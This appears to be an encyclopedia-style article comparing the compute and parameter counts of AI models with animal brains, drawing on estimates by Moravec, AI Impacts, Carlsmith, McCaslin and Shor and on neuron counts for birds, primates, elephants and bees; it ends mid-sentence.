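# Comparing AI model sizes and compute with animal brains

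## How brains and neural networks are put on one scale

Researchers and forecasters compare computers and artificial neural networks with animal brains by placing them on a common numerical scale, which lets them call a program bee-sized or mouse-sized. Forecasters began doing this well before deep learning, mainly to estimate when computers would be powerful enough to do what people do. Some comparisons match a network's size to the number of connections in a brain, while others match a machine's speed to an estimate of how much computation a brain performs each second. Both methods require converting biological measurements into computational ones, and the conversions differ so much that published figures for the human brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

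### Synapses, parameters and operations

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long, branching fibre when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The branches end at synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. A spike that reaches a synapse releases chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this change depends on the strength of the synapse, which learning can alter. The human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and, on most estimates, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

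An artificial neural network roughly copies this arrangement. Its units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple function. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A parameter therefore looks like the counterpart of a synapse, and rankings that place language models among the mammals depend on that similarity.

Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, or to imitate its cells, which can take far more computation. A computer's FLOP/s figure also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses, because chips do more operations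 per second on less precise numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists peak rates for Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, of 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹³ on 64-bit numbers, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

Comparisons also depend on whether one counts the compute used to run a network or to train it. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an output, and training compute is the total used to set its parameters. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A brain's FLOP/s figure should be compared with inference compute, since it describes a brain at work, although a brain, unlike most networks in use, keeps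 learning while it runs. A computer that reaches the figure for a mouse could run a mouse-sized network, but the network would behave like a mouse only if someone had already found the right training and carried it out.

### Moravec's ranking of animals and machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and detailed ranking. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he first estimated the human brain at roughly 10¹² operations per second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started instead from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion much as robot-vision programs did. The retina delivers about a million such detections ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each. Matching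 the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

A conversion from nerve tissue to MIPS lets us place any animal on the same scale as computers. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put insects at 10 MIPS, a guppy at 1,000, a lizard at 5,000, a mouse at 100,000 and a monkey at 5 million. He predicted that robots with a lizard's computing power would only follow their programs, those with a mouse's would learn from reward and punishment, and those with a monkey's would rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them.

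Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that a gram of tissue does the same amount of computation wherever it is, and Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Moravec's figures for insects also vary widely. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) equates insect brainpower with 1 MIPS, while the 2000 article gives 10 and the journal paper gives 100 for a housefly with 100,000 neurons. As an outside check on his human figure, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but the check depends on that fraction, which nobody had measured.

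### AI Impacts: counting messages

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared brains with computers by how fast they move information. Grace (2015) introduced this approach in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. Big computers often spend more effort moving information than calculating with it, and the brain may well do the same. Spikes are also easier to count than the brain's "operations", which nobody has identified. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS). On a computer, TEPS measures how fast the machine can search a large random graph by following the links ("edges") between points. In a brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, so the equivalent is the number of spikes that cross synapses each second.

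For the number of synapses, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* begins with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, where about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each make 1.4 × 10¹⁴. No convincing count exists for the rest of the brain. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy, so AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex. That gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* then multiplies by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

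- low end: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS
- high end: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best machine on the benchmark at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer, managed 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just inside the range.

Most of the 36-fold range in the estimate comes from the firing rate. Nobody can measure how often the average synapse carries a spike, so AI Impacts uses the average firing rate of neurons instead. The two rates would differ if neurons that fire more often tended to have more synapses, or fewer. The estimate also ignores whatever happens inside a neuron, and it treats one spike as equal to one step along a link in the benchmark's graphs. Those graphs are much sparser than a brain, with about 32 links per point compared with 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron.

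Comparing this estimate with others requires converting it to FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* does this using the ratio found in eight supercomputers, which delivered between one and two billion TEPS (GTEPS) for every trillion FLOP/s (TFLOPS). The result is 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The main text gives the ratio as 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOPS, the mean of the eight machines, but the calculation in the footnote uses 1.9, the median. Using 1.7 would give about 1.1 to 37.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a small change relative to the width of the range.

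The ratio itself is a bigger worry. It assigns about 500 FLOP (a trillion divided by 1.9 billion) to every spike that crosses a synapse. That number reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against wiring in a handful of supercomputers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether anything similar holds in brains. The FLOP/s figure should carry less weight than the TEPS figure, which is at least a count of something that happens in the brain, because it adds an assumption about machines.

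### Why the estimates lie so far apart

Some of the spread from 10¹² to 10²⁸ comes from disagreement about inputs. Carlsmith collects several estimates that all multiply synapses by firing rate. The lowest, by Robert Freitas in 1996, assumes 10¹⁰ neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron and 10 firings per second. Freitas divided the resulting 10¹⁴ bits per second into 64-bit words and got about 10¹² operations. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses per neuron, ten times the firing rate and 5 bits per signal, and got 10¹⁷, which is five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

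The rest comes from the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into software, worked out the cost of a simulation at successive depths. As Carlsmith reports them, the figures start at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons and end at 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules, far above even the range that AI Impacts quotes. Participants at a workshop on emulation thought the truth lay somewhere in between. AI Impacts lists the three levels they found most plausible:

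| Level of detail | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons as units that exchange spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour of the cells | 10²² |
| Chemistry of the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |

Researchers who want to copy a particular brain have reason to model it in fine detail, since they cannot be sure which details the copy depends on. A machine that only has to perform the same tasks may need much less detail. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His estimate could be right even if copying a brain takes more compute.

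### Carlsmith's formula, and a mouse

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on the report for "biological anchors", her 2020 method of forecasting AI from the estimated computation of brains and evolution. Carlsmith estimated an amount of computation sufficient to do what the brain does, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better-designed bridge might need fewer.

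His main method has two terms:

FLOP/s = (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per firing) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first term covers computation at synapses. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, lower than many earlier authors used, chiefly because spikes take energy. According to one study he relies on, 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He assigns 1 to 100 FLOP to each spike that arrives at a synapse. One FLOP is enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's strength to the next cell's voltage. The upper figure of 100 leaves a margin above a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how the spike's effect rises and fades.

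The second term is the compute needed to determine whether each neuron fires. It may be significant even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to repeat this calculation a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. The least demanding rule in modern neural networks, computed every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A simple spiking model takes about 10,000, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through the cell membrane, takes about a million.

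For a human brain, each term ranges from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith uses that as his overall range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

The formula works for any animal with known cell counts. Take a mouse to have 7 × 10⁷ neurons and 10¹² synapses, and use Carlsmith's ranges with the middle of each on a logarithmic scale:

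| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Synapse term | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| Neuron term | 7 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹³ |
| **Mouse total, FLOP/s** | **1.1 × 10¹¹** | **4 × 10¹²** | **1.7 × 10¹⁴** |

The synapse count is the weaker of the two inputs. It implies about 14,000 synapses per neuron, more than the 1,000 to 10,000 that Carlsmith gives as the human average. With 3,000 per neuron, the central total drops to 1.4 × 10¹².

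Shiller, who wants to know how many AI systems of a morally interesting kind the world's chips could run, adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for a human. Dividing that by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, gives 10¹² for a mouse, which is close to the result of the longer calculation. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because both start from Carlsmith's budget. Moravec's mouse estimate of 100,000 MIPS, or 10¹¹ instructions per second, has a separate origin, but it is 40 times below the central figure, at the very bottom of the range. On any of these numbers, a single B200 at its 8-bit peak far exceeds a mouse, and it reaches nine times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for a person. On this accounting, the missing piece is a trained network to run on the chip. The comparison of honeybees with image classifiers uses the same style of calculation with smaller numbers.

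### Does counting firings miss the computation?

The formula counts no computation at a synapse when no spike arrives. Many brain simulations do count it, because they update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond and 1 FLOP per synapse per step, a human brain would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for its synapses alone, and a mouse brain would need 10¹⁵, about 250 times its central estimate. Carlsmith replies that if a synapse's strength stays the same between spikes, there is nothing to compute, and that skipping the steps without a spike is an engineering problem. He admits that this choice is "doing a lot of work".

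Brains also signal in ways other than spikes. Neurons release slower chemicals that drift through the tissue, some pass current directly to their neighbours, and glia, the brain's other main cell type, respond to nearby synapses. Carlsmith accepts that several of these matter to behaviour, but he doubts that they add much to the compute required, since most are slow or rare, or act on whole groups of cells at once. Releasing a single packet of one kind of signalling molecule can take about 400 spikes, and a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. This reasoning applies less well to direct electrical connections, which are fast and might need updating at every time step, but his impression is that specialists treat them as minor. For learning, he allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per firing, which covers the standard models of how synapses change and does not alter his overall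 range.

These replies are reasonable, but they rely heavily on what neuroscientists emphasise, and the field has not yet produced a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of conditions. The method could also give too high an estimate. Carlsmith tries it on Nvidia's V100 chip, whose capacity is known, as if he didn't know how the chip worked. The V100 has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Counting transistors therefore overstates its capacity by a factor of about 200,000, and counting synapses might similarly overstate a brain's.

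### One neuron, seven layers

A more pointed objection concerns the second term. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021; Carlsmith read the 2020 preprint) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep with 128 channels in each layer. The difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which makes the neuron's branches respond to combinations of inputs in complicated ways. When they removed its effect from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

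Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, 20,000 times the highest per-neuron figure in his own range. At that rate, a human brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a mouse brain would need 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 350,000 times the central mouse figure above.

He calls the result suggestive but does not adopt it. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might find a smaller network. They also required a very close match to both the voltage and the timing of each spike, and a brain may not depend on such precision. Finally, predicting a system can take more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane could not be used as one.

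Carlsmith adds an argument from anatomy. A neuron's input branches form a tree, and a tree with a thousand inputs has only a limited number of places where signals can combine. In his example, a plain neuron that sums 1,000 inputs takes about 1,010 FLOP per step, and one with ten branches that each do some processing of their own takes only 1,120. But this example counts FLOP per time step, while his synapse budget counts spikes. If a simulation had to recompute a hundred or a thousand branches in every neuron at every step, the total could rise by a similar factor. Carlsmith names processing in the branches as probably the largest uncertainty in his budget for firing decisions.

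An error of this sort would barely change the order of the animals. If every neuron needs 20,000 times more compute than the formula allows, a mouse still ranks below a monkey and above a bee, and only the machines rank lower than before. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Carlsmith thinks success would be very strong evidence against the simple models. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him on the report, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

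## Birds and primates: does neuron count predict intelligence?

Ranking animals by computation helps forecasters only if animals with larger brains are generally more capable, regardless of how their brains are designed. If a monkey's abilities depend on some peculiarity of its brain tissue, a computer with the same FLOP/s as the monkey's brain may have none of them. Tegan McCaslin's *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2019) examines this question by comparing two birds with two primates.

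Some species may be more intelligent because they have more neurons or synapses, or because their brains are better structured, with a larger forebrain or a better arrangement of tissue. Both surely contribute, but nobody knows in what proportion. If primates far outperformed birds with the same number of neurons, that would suggest that evolution's main difficulty was finding a good design, and AI developers might face a similar difficulty however much computing power they had. Similar performance would suggest that quite different designs work, given enough neurons.

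### Why birds

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, with neurons in vertical columns. In the equivalent region in birds, the pallium, neurons are instead grouped in clusters called nuclei. Yet birds can have as many neurons as small monkeys, because their neurons are smaller and closer together. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass (*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, 2016).

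Birds are also better evidence than primates that intelligence evolves easily. Humans had to come from a branch of the evolutionary tree that produced high intelligence, so we would see the success of primates even if intelligence rarely evolved. Birds are on a separate branch and independently evolved some intelligence, though less than humans.

Bird and mammal brains have a good deal in common. The pyramidal cell, the most abundant neuron in the mammalian cortex, is also common in the bird pallium, and the structures beneath the cortex are largely the same in both groups. According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, a review of research on animal intelligence, parts of the pallium that handle the senses also have some layers and columns. Comparing birds with primates therefore means comparing two arrangements of similar parts. McCaslin points out that octopuses, which share no brain structures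 with vertebrates, are also cognitively advanced, but her study did not include them.

### The survey

Only five primates had a known neuron count within the range of birds, and biologists had published little about the behaviour of three of them. That left two monkeys, which McCaslin paired with two parrots:

| | Neurons in whole brain | Brain mass |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g |
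| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g |

A rook would have matched the owl monkey equally well, but the two parrots are about as closely related to each other as the two monkeys are. The twofold gap in neurons is modest, about the smallest that reliably went with a difference in performance in AI Impacts' analysis of laboratory tests on primates.

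McCaslin searched English-language journals for reports of behaviour in the wild that suggested learning, flexibility or problem-solving, and widened the search to each animal's genus. She excluded trained animals. The observations fell into eight categories, including tool use, choice of shelter, group life and play. This review supplied the material for the survey but did not include a ranking.

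She then summarised each animal's behaviour in each category, removing details that would identify it as a bird or a primate where possible. Raters compared the summaries and scored them for "cognitive complexity", a term she preferred because people attach so many meanings to "intelligence". They also scored how much evidence each category gave about intelligence. A pilot went to 12 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and to a panel of six that included McCaslin, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. The final version had four categories and went to 104 workers, of whom 77 showed they understood the instructions adequately. AI Impacts gives a total of 83 participants, presumably these 77 and the panel. The workers were not experts on animals or intelligence, and at least one panel member, McCaslin, knew which animal was which.

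### What the raters thought

The table gives the differences in average score from the final survey. Each has a margin of 0.3 or 0.4 points, and an asterisk marks those with a p-value below 0.01.

| | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7* | 3.6* | 0.1 | No reports for either |
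| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0* | 1.0* |
| Social dynamics | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | No data | −0.4 | 0.1 | No data |

Raters judged tool use the most informative category. When AI Impacts weighted the scores by importance, the two larger-brained animals scored higher than the two smaller-brained ones. Neither birds nor primates scored higher as a group, because the monkeys' lead in navigation roughly offset the parrots' lead in social behaviour. The panel's answers were similar, but it ranked the owl monkey clearly last and the squirrel monkey slightly above the macaw.

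The advantage of the larger brains comes almost entirely from tool use. On a plain average of the differences in the table, squirrel monkeys score 1.3 points higher than owl monkeys, and macaws score 0.8 higher than grey parrots. Without tool use, the first gap shrinks to 0.05 and the second reverses to −0.13.

The tool-use scores are also the most vulnerable to gaps in the literature. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so she followed the usual convention and treated the ability as absent. But grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Both small-brained animals are warier of unfamiliar objects than the other two, and much of the grey parrot material came from two publications by one author. Raters were in effect comparing descriptions of tool use with no description at all. McCaslin acknowledges that this may have inflated the difference, although she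 finds it striking that there was good evidence of tool use for both larger-brained animals and for neither smaller-brained one.

### How far the result goes

McCaslin calls the method noisy and unvalidated, and says the data "weakly supports" the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. With so few genera, she could not separate the effects of neuron count, architecture and other differences between species. She also could not tell whether the bird design would keep working at larger sizes, because no living bird has many more brain neurons than a macaw.

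McCaslin defends the survey's use of lay raters by arguing that people can judge intelligence from little evidence. In one study, strangers who watched a short video of someone reading aloud gave ratings that correlated at 0.38 with that person's test score. But they were judging another human from a society they knew. There is better support for using behaviour in the wild as evidence of intelligence. Simon Reader and colleagues counted reports of tool use, social learning and similar behaviour across primates, and the counts correlated at 0.7 with performance in laboratory tests. That result supports using behaviour reports more than it supports having untrained readers score summaries of them. McCaslin suggests trying the method on humans and chimpanzees, where the right order is known.

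Larger studies find a loose link between neuron count and ability. Daniel Sol and colleagues estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (2022) and found that species with more neurons in the pallium innovate more. The evidence from primates is less consistent. The German Primate Center gave three lemur species a standard set of tests and reported the results in *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence* (2020). According to IFLScience, the lemurs' overall scores were comparable with those of larger-brained monkeys and apes, and they beat the great apes at following another individual's gaze and working out its intentions. That study concerned brain size, which is only a rough guide to neuron count. In *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, Song, Heldstab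 and colleagues (2026) found that bigger-brained primates perform better on cognitive measures, but brain size predicted their sensory and motor abilities about equally well.

A large brain therefore also serves functions other than intelligence. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, calculate that body mass accounts for around 90% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among primates and 88% among parrots and songbirds. They call neuron counts "noisy" predictors of cognition, and evidence from within species supports this. Guppies bred for larger brains perform better on some tests, but researchers found no such effect of neuron number in laboratory mice.

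Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the search for a brain measure that predicts intelligence. They argue that thinking evolved together with particular bodies and senses, so there is no single quantity called intelligence for neuron count to predict, and that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated mechanism. They compare the search to arguing over whether an engine's volume or its number of cylinders best describes how it works. A forecaster could fairly reply that more neurons may still bring more abilities on average, but a phrase like "mouse-level" would then be much less informative, because it would no longer imply any particular set of skills.

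### The elephant, and which neurons to count

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant. They broke down the right half of its brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, counted the neurons in samples, and doubled the result. The human cerebellum figure below is the total minus the other parts.

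| Neurons, in billions | Elephant | Human | Elephant ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 257 | 86 | 3.0 |
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 | 16.3 | 0.34 |
| Cerebellum | 250.7 | 69 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Cortical neuron count ranks elephants much closer to most people's impression of their intelligence than whole-brain count does. Whole-brain count puts elephants far above people. Cortical count puts them below the great apes, which have about 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons, and above macaques and baboons, which have 1 to 3 billion. Nearly all the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that these neurons help control the trunk.

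Counting only cortical neurons gives the elephant a plausible rank, but Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined count for cortex and cerebellum best matched cognitive ability, and the elephant is a clear exception to that. The cerebellum also exchanges signals with the whole cortex and contributes to cognition in humans, so there should be a better reason for excluding it than that doing so improves the ranking.

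Whales provided a more independent check. An older method had given the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons and a pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that these counts rested on too few samples. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) applied the elephant method to one minke whale and found 3.2 billion. The pilot whale figure now looks doubtful too, and Caspar and colleagues have withdrawn an argument against neuron counts that relied on such numbers. This removes an apparent counterexample to the cortical measure, but it doesn't show that cortical neurons make an animal intelligent.

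The result of AI Impacts' comparison depends on which neurons are counted. McCaslin matched the animals on whole-brain counts, but parrots have a much larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals have in the cortex. Published counts give the macaw 1.9 billion pallial neurons against the squirrel monkey's 1.34 billion cortical neurons, and the grey parrot 0.85 billion against the owl monkey's 0.44 billion. The larger animal in each group still has more, but the birds have 1.4 and 1.9 times as many as the monkeys they were matched with. If the raters were right that the birds and primates are equally intelligent, each cortical neuron in a monkey must contribute more to intelligence than each pallial neuron in a parrot, which would be evidence in favour of the primate design.

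### When the second brain is an artificial network

Scott Alexander drew bolder conclusions about AI in *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He saw no particular reason for AI researchers to imitate the columns of the primate cortex, since birds do as well without them. He also suggested that an AI that works like an animal brain should gain ability roughly in proportion to its computing power.

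The study modestly supports the point about columns. Evolution produced capable animals with two different arrangements of cortex, so the mammalian arrangement is probably not the only one that works. But an artificial network differs from a mammal's brain much more than a parrot's brain does. Its units are not living cells, and its parameters correspond to synapses, which nobody counted in these four species.

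The survey provides no evidence that intelligence grows in proportion to neuron count. It compared only two brain sizes in each group, which is too few to show the shape of a curve, and most of the gap it measured reflects whether anyone had seen the animal use a tool. When McCaslin considered how large a difference to expect, she supposed that intelligence might rise with the logarithm of neuron count. Each doubling of neurons would then add the same amount of intelligence, and returns to extra computing power would shrink.

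Natural selection has tuned every living brain for survival, and every adult animal in the wild has learned from its surroundings, so neuron count can be a rough guide to the remaining differences between animals. An artificial network of a given size, however, may be well trained or untrained, so even a perfect correlation between neuron count and intelligence in animals would not show how well the network would perform. Finding out requires testing a network and an animal on the same task, as the comparison with honeybees tries to do.

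## Honeybees against image classifiers

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, few enough that by 2020 ordinary neural networks could match its brain in compute. Ajeya Cotra used this comparison to check her biological anchors forecast. If brain compute is a fair guide to ability, a model that uses about as much compute as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee.

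### Cotra's check

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She started from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain and had to decide how much more or less a model built with 2020 methods would need. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, used about as much compute as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used somewhat more compute and seemed to her more sophisticated. She also thought image classifiers with a bee's compute were about as good as bees at visual tasks. After weighing these examples against comparisons of machines with bodily organs, she settled on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the human brain.

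She used the animals mainly to rule out very large errors in her estimates. If a transformative model needed ten orders of magnitude more training compute than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly, whose brain is a hundredth the size of a bee's. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither seemed true, so she thought an error of several orders of magnitude was fairly unlikely. The argument assumes that her estimates of how training compute grows with model size are correct. It is also much stronger evidence against an error of ten orders of magnitude than against one of two or three, because "about as sophisticated as a bee" is a loose description.

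Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, could not make sense of the comparison between AlphaStar and a bee. He asked "Impressive at what?" and suggested multiplayer games or stinging people. Whether the two match also depends on the unit, since AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters and a bee has about ten times as many synapses.

### What bees can do

Biologists have tested bees on abstract tasks. Aysja Johnson compiled many of the results for AI Impacts in a catalogue of what honeybees and ants can do. Many of the experiments use a Y-maze. The insect sees a picture in one chamber, then chooses between two pictures in the next and gets sugar for choosing correctly.

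In one experiment, bees learned to add one to a number of shapes if the shapes were blue and to subtract one if they were yellow. After 100 training trials, they chose correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another experiment, bees that had learned to pick the matching colour went on to pick the matching pattern of stripes. Some applied the rule to colours after learning it with smells. They chose correctly 70 to 80% of the time, where chance was also 50%.

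Johnson expresses doubts about several entries. Bees preferred an empty picture to one with shapes 64% of the time, which the experimenters interpreted as evidence that bees understand zero, though other explanations are possible. In a well-known test of counting, around 80% of the bees ignored the number of landmarks and chose the nearer feeder. Bees also skipped hard choices about 10% more often than easy ones, but they may just have learned to associate certain pictures with leaving. Johnson calls some studies of how ants communicate directions potentially dubious.

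The catalogue contains no AI systems. To compare a bee with a model, someone had to find a task that both had attempted.

### The maze and the benchmark

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, compared bees with image classifiers on few-shot image classification. In this task, the learner sees only a few examples of each category and must then sort new images. Shor reasoned that a system that learns new tasks quickly could have a large effect on the world, so the skill is relevant to transformative AI in a way that arithmetic is not. She admitted that this theoretical case is weak and that she chose the task mainly because both bee researchers and computer scientists had studied it.

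For the bees, she used a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues in Australia. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and flew through a hole in it into a second chamber. There it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, one of which had sugar behind it. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Over about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees learned to land on the picture that matched the sample.

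The researchers then changed the four pictures so that none was identical to the sample but one belonged to the same category. The bees chose that one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though nobody had trained them to match by category. When all the pictures were the same, they chose at random, so they were not smelling the sugar. They also succeeded with grey versions, which rules out colour as the only cue. In a separate test, bees learned to distinguish pictures within a category, so they weren't grouping them merely because they couldn't tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues still thought the bees might be comparing a combination of simple features, such as a horizon or a round outline, without any concept of a landscape or a flower.

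The bees did no better at finding identical pictures, which Shor attributes to their eyesight. She estimates that each eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels, and that each picture would have covered only about 20 × 20 pixels when seen from the second chamber.

The closest benchmark for models was CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in 100 categories. A model gets one example from each of five categories and then classifies a new image. Choosing among five is harder than choosing among four, so Shor converted the bees' score. She treated each choice as a set of yes-or-no judgements with a fixed error rate, and estimated that the bees' 60% on four categories corresponds to about 55% on five. Published models scored from about 70% to 90%. She chose the weakest, by Lee and colleagues (2019), which scored 72.8%.

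The match is therefore imperfect. The model was more accurate than the bees, but Shor suspected its images were easier, because the two kinds of flower in the maze looked very similar.

### A thousandfold gap

Shor estimated the bee's compute with Carlsmith's formula, assuming that bee neurons work like human ones. She took a third of the total, because about a third of the bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which she took to be the main regions for vision and learning. She then multiplied by five seconds per choice. The table gives her central estimate and the results of the same calculation at both ends of Carlsmith's ranges.

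| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, FLOP/s | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Neurons, FLOP/s | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| One third of the brain, FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Five seconds, FLOP per image | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| **Bee ÷ model (2 × 10⁷ FLOP)** | **17** | **1,000** | **about 90,000** |

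Neurons account for most of the central estimate, because a bee has only about 1,000 synapses per neuron. Estimates of the compute needed to decide whether a neuron fires span four orders of magnitude, so the ratio depends largely on the least certain number in the formula.

Shor chose the five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". Zhang and colleagues ran ten-minute tests in which about ten bees made about two visits each. That allows about 30 seconds per visit, including flying time and the gaps between bees. Using half a second instead of five would reduce the gap to a factor of 100.

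For the model, she scaled down the known cost of a similar network, ResNet-18, which takes about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a 112 × 112 image. The chosen model, a ResNet-12, has 12 layers instead of 18 and takes a smaller image:

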